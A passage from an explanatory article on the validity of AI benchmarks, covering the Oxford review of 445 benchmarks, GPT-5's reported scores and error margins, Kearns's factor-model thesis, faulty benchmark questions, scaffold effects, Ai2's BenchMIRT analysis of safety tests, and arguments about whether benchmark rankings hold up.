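Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI did use benchmarks as evidence, writing that GPT-5 was "much smarter across the board, as reflected by" its results. It reported scores of 94.6% on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, 74.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, 84.2% on MMMU, which combines text and images, and 46.2% on the hard version of HealthBench, a medical test. GPT-5 pro, a version that reasons for longer, scored 88.4% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The Register reprinted these figures in its report on the review, the most direct comparison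 any outlet made between the Oxford findings and a company's claims.

The comparison is fair as far as it goes. AIME, the first test on OpenAI's list, is the one Bean and colleagues use to illustrate unrepresentative questions. OpenAI also gave the SWE-bench score without a margin of error. It ran the test on 477 tasks, and by the formula in Miller's paper the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.749 × 0.251/477) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points.

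A range of roughly 71% to 79% is still a strong result, though a rival a point or two behind might be just as good. Concluding from a handful of scores that a model is "smarter across the board" is a larger step. Raji and colleagues had criticised this kind of claim about general ability in 2021.

But the review cannot show that any of these scores was wrong. Its sample stopped at the end of 2024, and the AIME questions and HealthBench both date from 2025. OpenAI had also done some of what the review recommends. It based HealthBench on realistic scenarios and on criteria written by physicians, and it told readers that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. On an internal test of professional work in more than 40 occupations, OpenAI found GPT-5 as good as experts or better in roughly half the cases. Outsiders could not check that result at the launch. In late September, as Gülen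 mentions, OpenAI released a set of tests covering 44 occupations.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) hardly came up in the coverage. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Goldman reported that Altman had called GPT-5 a "significant step" towards it. A more cautious launch statement in VentureBeat called AGI "a weakly defined term" and said GPT-5 was not yet "fully human-level AGI" and lacked persistent memory and autonomy, among other things.

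Gizmodo, Dataconomy, Computing, Tom's Guide and Digit did not mention AGI in their reports on the review. Synnistry, a small site, mentioned it in *New Study Claims AI Benchmarks Fail to Measure Real Intelligence*, but misreported the review's advice. It said Bean and colleagues called for new tests of creativity, adaptability and contextual reasoning to replace tests of factual recall and niche tasks. Bean and colleagues ask test builders to define what each test measures. They do not recommend testing any particular abilities, and a narrow test of factual recall could fit their advice.

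None of those five sites printed an AI company's reply to the review either. The only company statement they printed was Google's about Gemma. Tom's Guide ended by wondering whether AI companies would adopt the recommendations, but Bean, Kearns and colleagues had addressed these mainly to benchmark developers, and about half of the papers in their sample came from teams with no industry members.

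## Responses from evaluation researchers and benchmark builders, November 2025 to December 2026

NBC News asked two people who work on AI evaluation about the review. Nikola Jurkovic of METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, welcomed the review's checklist. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and lead author of the MMLU benchmark, said that models often score high on a benchmark without achieving its goal. Both comments fit the review's argument, but neither is an independent check of its figures.

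### Tests built from paid work

NBC's coverage of the review also mentioned two newer benchmarks, OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which Hendrycks's centre built with the data company Scale AI. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, compared them on the group's podcast in 2026. In GDPval, a model receives a work task with the documents it needs and produces a document in response. The Remote Labor Index uses real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, most of them involving images or other media. Human graders see the client's brief and the work the client accepted, then judge whether the AI's version would probably have satisfied the client too.

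GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both more realistic than most of the 445 benchmarks in the review, but Burnham said that models had nearly saturated the first and were not even close on the second. Asked to draw the Superman logo for the Remote Labor Index, one model submitted an unrecognisable blob. GDPval gives models clearly defined tasks, and Burnham reads a high score as evidence that AI can do self-contained pieces of office work. That falls short of showing that AI can replace office workers, who also have to find out what the task is.

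Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski, who was more concerned, said that GDPval's makers had hoped it would give early warning of automation, but that its scores did not seem to match productivity statistics. Adamczewski had also expected models that could answer half of GPQA's science questions to have much larger economic effects, and suspected that long, messy real-world tasks are inherently hard to turn into a benchmark.

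Their host also asked whether anyone could build a benchmark that only an artificial general intelligence could master. Adamczewski did not find the label useful, because AI systems' abilities are so uneven that they could transform the economy before they can do everything people do. Burnham thought a very large collection of tasks was possible but expensive, and was more interested in generalisation. Burnham suggested keeping two very different tests secret, such as office chores and new video games, and seeing whether models improve on both at once. Burnham conceded that the results could still mislead if an AI company happened to have bought training material resembling one of the tests.

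### The Oxford team's article in Transformer

The Oxford team argued its case to a wider audience in Transformer in December 2025, comparing AI benchmarks to the LinkedIn puzzle games that tell players they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". Bean and colleagues also repeated the claim that about half of the reviewed papers lacked a clear definition, which is harsher than their paper's figures.

The reviewer's remark about "well-known practices", which they quoted again, suggests that their advice is sound, but it is less reassuring about whether benchmark makers will follow it, since those who already know the practices may have other reasons for skipping them. The article proposes one incentive, which is for conference reviewers to ask for uncertainty estimates with every new benchmark. It also suggests that researchers who want to make larger claims combine several precisely defined benchmarks.

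### Can many imperfect tests make a good one?

That suggestion leads to the main counterargument to the gloomier press reports, which the review's second author had already made. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis supervised by Adam Mahdi and posted online in February 2026, starts from the point that people care whether a model can do mathematics, not what it scores on a particular test. A single flawed test would be a poor measure of that ability, but there are many, and Kearns argues that combining them should improve the estimate "simply by the law of large numbers".

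Averaging scores across tests reduces errors that are unrelated to one another. If one test has confusing wording and another has a few wrong answers in its key, the errors will partly cancel out. Averaging does not remove errors that push every score in the same direction. If a company's training data contains all the public mathematics tests, averaging its model's scores on them gives a more precise estimate that is still too high.

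Epoch AI's Capabilities Index already combines results from 59 benchmarks into scores for 264 models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that tests can be combined this way because many of the same models have taken many of the same tests, which links one test's scale to another's. But putting the tests on one scale assumes that they measure some common ability, and Kearns wanted to know what it is.

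### Kearns's model

If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, models that do well on one should do well on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on, say, a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If all tests correlate equally, there is no evidence for a separate mathematical ability.

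Psychologists look for such patterns with a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is a shorter list of the model's underlying abilities, L is how much each score depends on each ability, and e is the error specific to each test. Only x is observed, and the software estimates the rest from the correlations among scores.

Ilić and Gignac had found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the scores of 591 language models, and they called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns objected that language models differ enormously in size, measured by their number of parameters (adjustable values), and suspected that the factor mostly reflected size. Similarly, if children aged five to fifteen took tests of reading, arithmetic and running, the older children would do better on all three, and a factor analysis that did not account for age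 could produce a "general ability" that was mostly age.

Computer scientists use a different method that starts from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size or the computation used to train it. Ruan and colleagues replaced size with abilities extracted from benchmark scores by principal component analysis, which looks for the few combinations of scores that explain the most variation. This technique in effect sets e to zero, so a model that loses marks because of one test's odd answer format appears to lack ability. Kearns also expected the largest component to be another stand-in for size.

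The thesis combines the two methods. It keeps the error term and makes each ability depend partly on size:

f = w log n + ε

where n is the number of parameters, w says how strongly each ability grows with size, and ε is whatever size does not explain. Kearns also transformed the scores, because accuracy on a multiple-choice test starts at the level of guessing, rises, and flattens out near 100%.

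The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Kearns used 4,395 models and 19 sets of questions from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to working out what shape a piece of code draws. With the transformed scores, adding size had these effects on the fit:

| Measure of fit | Without size | With size | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
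| CFI | 0.984 | 0.978 | higher |
| RMSEA | 0.062 | 0.068 | lower |
| AIC | 222,038 | 218,743 | lower |
| BIC | 222,703 | 219,439 | lower |

The simpler version does slightly better on CFI and RMSEA, which measure how closely a model reproduces the observed pattern of scores. The version that includes size does better on AIC and BIC, which measure how likely the data are under a model, with a penalty for each extra quantity it has to estimate. Kearns bases the case for including size on AIC and BIC.

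Kearns also concludes in the thesis that the dominant general factor is "illusory". This seems to me to go further than the results, because the evidence is confounded. One factor explained 72% of the shared variance in the plain factor model, while the two largest explained 41% and 36% in Kearns's full model. But the two largest already explained 41% and 37% in the version with transformed scores and no size variable, so the transformation, rather than the addition of size, appears to have split the dominant factor. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. This is decent evidence that the tasks share something besides size, which helps the argument for combining them.

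Kearns then tested how well the method predicts scores on a hidden task. Kearns hid each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated every model's abilities from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities relate to the hidden task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for Kearns's method, 1.473 for the method of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.561 for predictions from model size alone. Kearns's method was the most accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks.

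The thesis reports that its method's lead over that of Ruan and colleagues was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test treats the two methods' errors as unrelated, although both methods were predicting the same tasks. Comparing the errors task by task, as Miller recommends for benchmark questions, gives p of about 0.18, which is still not significant. One task, about working out when someone was free to go somewhere, accounts for 70% of the gap. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99.

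Kearns acknowledges that the questions were all multiple-choice and rather contrived, and that none concerned safety. The hidden task always came from the same benchmark as the other 18, BIG-Bench Hard, so the test would have missed a flaw common to the whole benchmark. The thesis offers a quantitative way to check construct validity, which the review's checklist mostly does not. Bean and colleagues give factor analysis one sentence, noting that it is less applicable to individual benchmarks.

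Other researchers have not settled on Kearns's answer. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses the same leaderboard but keeps a general ability alongside domain-specific skills, and reports more accurate rankings than competing methods. It builds on item response theory, a family of models from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data that such methods usually handle.

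### Faulty questions and test conditions

In the same month as the review, Stanford researchers released *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), a method for finding bad questions in existing benchmarks. They reasoned that models that do well on a test overall should also tend to do well on each question, so an expert should check any question that strong models keep missing and weak ones get right. In a summary for the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers say they tried this on nine benchmarks and had experts check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those questions (42 of 50) were faulty. That figure covers only the most suspicious questions, so it doesn't measure the share of bad questions in the whole test.

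Their results for GSM8K complicate the view that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. About 30 of the first 100 questions had a fault, and in more than 90% of those cases the fault was in the automatic grading. For instance, a grading program may reject "$4.00" when the listed answer is "4". Such errors make models look worse than they are. Correcting GSM8K's faults moved the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest.

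A later project, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), found that 95% of its 200 most suspicious examples from seven benchmarks had mislabelled answers. Searches like these find questions that are inconsistent with the rest of a test, so they would have missed the chest drains in the collapsed-lung X-rays.

Epoch AI reported in *Why benchmarking is hard* that the largest differences in scores on programming tasks came from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. GPT-5's published score on this test had a sampling margin of about 3.9 points, so an error bar of the kind the review asks for would cover only part of the uncertainty.

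*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI later stopped using SWE-bench Verified, partly because many of its tasks were broken and could reject correct solutions.

Prompts mattered less on simpler tests. When Epoch AI varied the instructions and settings for an OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, this difference was not statistically significant. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported the range but left out that qualification. It also linked Epoch's findings to the Oxford review of 445 benchmarks, which Epoch's article does not do. Stanford's summary does not mention the review either. Kearns's thesis, written before the review came out, does not include it in the reference list.

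Epoch AI also compared companies' published GPQA scores with its own runs to check whether developers inflate their results. Most scores agreed closely, so systematic overstatement seemed rare. GPQA is only one fairly simple test, but the finding suggests that its published scores are sound and that the debate should be about what they mean.

### What safety benchmarks track

Some November 2025 headlines had called AI safety tests heavily flawed, on the strength of a review that gave few separate figures for them. Better evidence arrived on 1 September 2026 with Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026). Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, was one of the 14 institutions behind the Oxford review, though its announcement of BenchMIRT does not mention it. Its researchers took the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and let a statistical model work out which abilities lay behind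 them. The model found two, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety. They then correlated each benchmark's scores with both. A selection follows, with the plus and minus signs left out:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
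| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Dangerous scientific and technical knowledge | 0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ is the clearest case of poor construct validity here. One of its questions concerns a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A model can get it wrong because it is prejudiced about age or because it loses track of who is who, and the correlations suggest that the second matters more. WMDP scores tend to fall as reasoning scores rise, because WMDP counts ignorance of dangerous material as the good result and more capable models know more.

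Still, six of the ten safety benchmarks lined up well with the safety dimension. That is a milder verdict than "heavily flawed", but the dimension is derived from these same tests, so if they all missed the same danger, their results would still agree. Ai2 notes that the models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and that a different mix of benchmarks might produce different dimensions. For predicting which models will do best on unseen questions, the ordinary average score works slightly better than BenchMIRT.

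### Rankings and absolute scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, has offered the most developed defence of benchmarks, though he concedes nearly all of the critics' points. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* described him as someone who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

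Hardt explains the reasoning in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but rankings often do. To test this, researchers built ImageNot, a collection deliberately different from ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress of the 2010s. They trained the best-known ImageNet systems on ImageNot from scratch, and the systems ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

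Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford also cites the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues made in 2019, on which accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points but the order of the systems hardly changed. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo concludes that critics and defenders of benchmarks are often talking about different uses of the same number. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs a compass and can tolerate a score that is ten points too high, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe to release needs a certificate, which requires the absolute score to be meaningful.

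The distinction is useful, but rankings of today's language models also need checking before anyone relies on them. The evidence for stable rankings comes mainly from image recognition, where every system learned from the same training data. Hardt says language models have lost this advantage. Their developers train them on different and mostly undisclosed text, so a worse model may rank higher simply because it "crammed better for the test". Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice material before the test. In rankings that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models can also change the order at the top.

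### AI ability in 2025 and 2026

Gizmodo wrote in November 2025 that AI models were "dumber than you think". Results from other tests help show whether rising scores reflected real progress.

The makers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had worked to make it last, but the host of Epoch AI's podcast said models seemed to be nearing saturation on such tests within a year or two. A sceptic could still doubt that high benchmark scores show ability beyond the benchmark.

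That reply is less convincing when applied to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which gifted school students write full proofs. In 2025 Google submitted its AI's solutions anonymously, and they reached the gold-medal standard. Burnham pointed out that the judges marked them by the same process as the students' work, with two judges scoring each solution against a detailed rubric. Contest problems are not mathematical research, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that high mathematics scores were mostly due to bad tests.

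The point does not extend to every kind of work. In MirrorCode, a programming benchmark that Adamczewski helped to build, an AI system has to recreate an existing program from its documentation, and can run the original but not see its code. Adamczewski said on the podcast that AI had recreated a program whose original has about 16,000 lines, and roughly guessed that the job might take an unaided engineer several weeks. The best systems had not yet completed the hardest tasks, of around 100,000 lines, though Adamczewski thought they probably would if allowed to work for longer. These tasks specify exactly what the finished program must do, so success on them is weak evidence about projects with vague goals.
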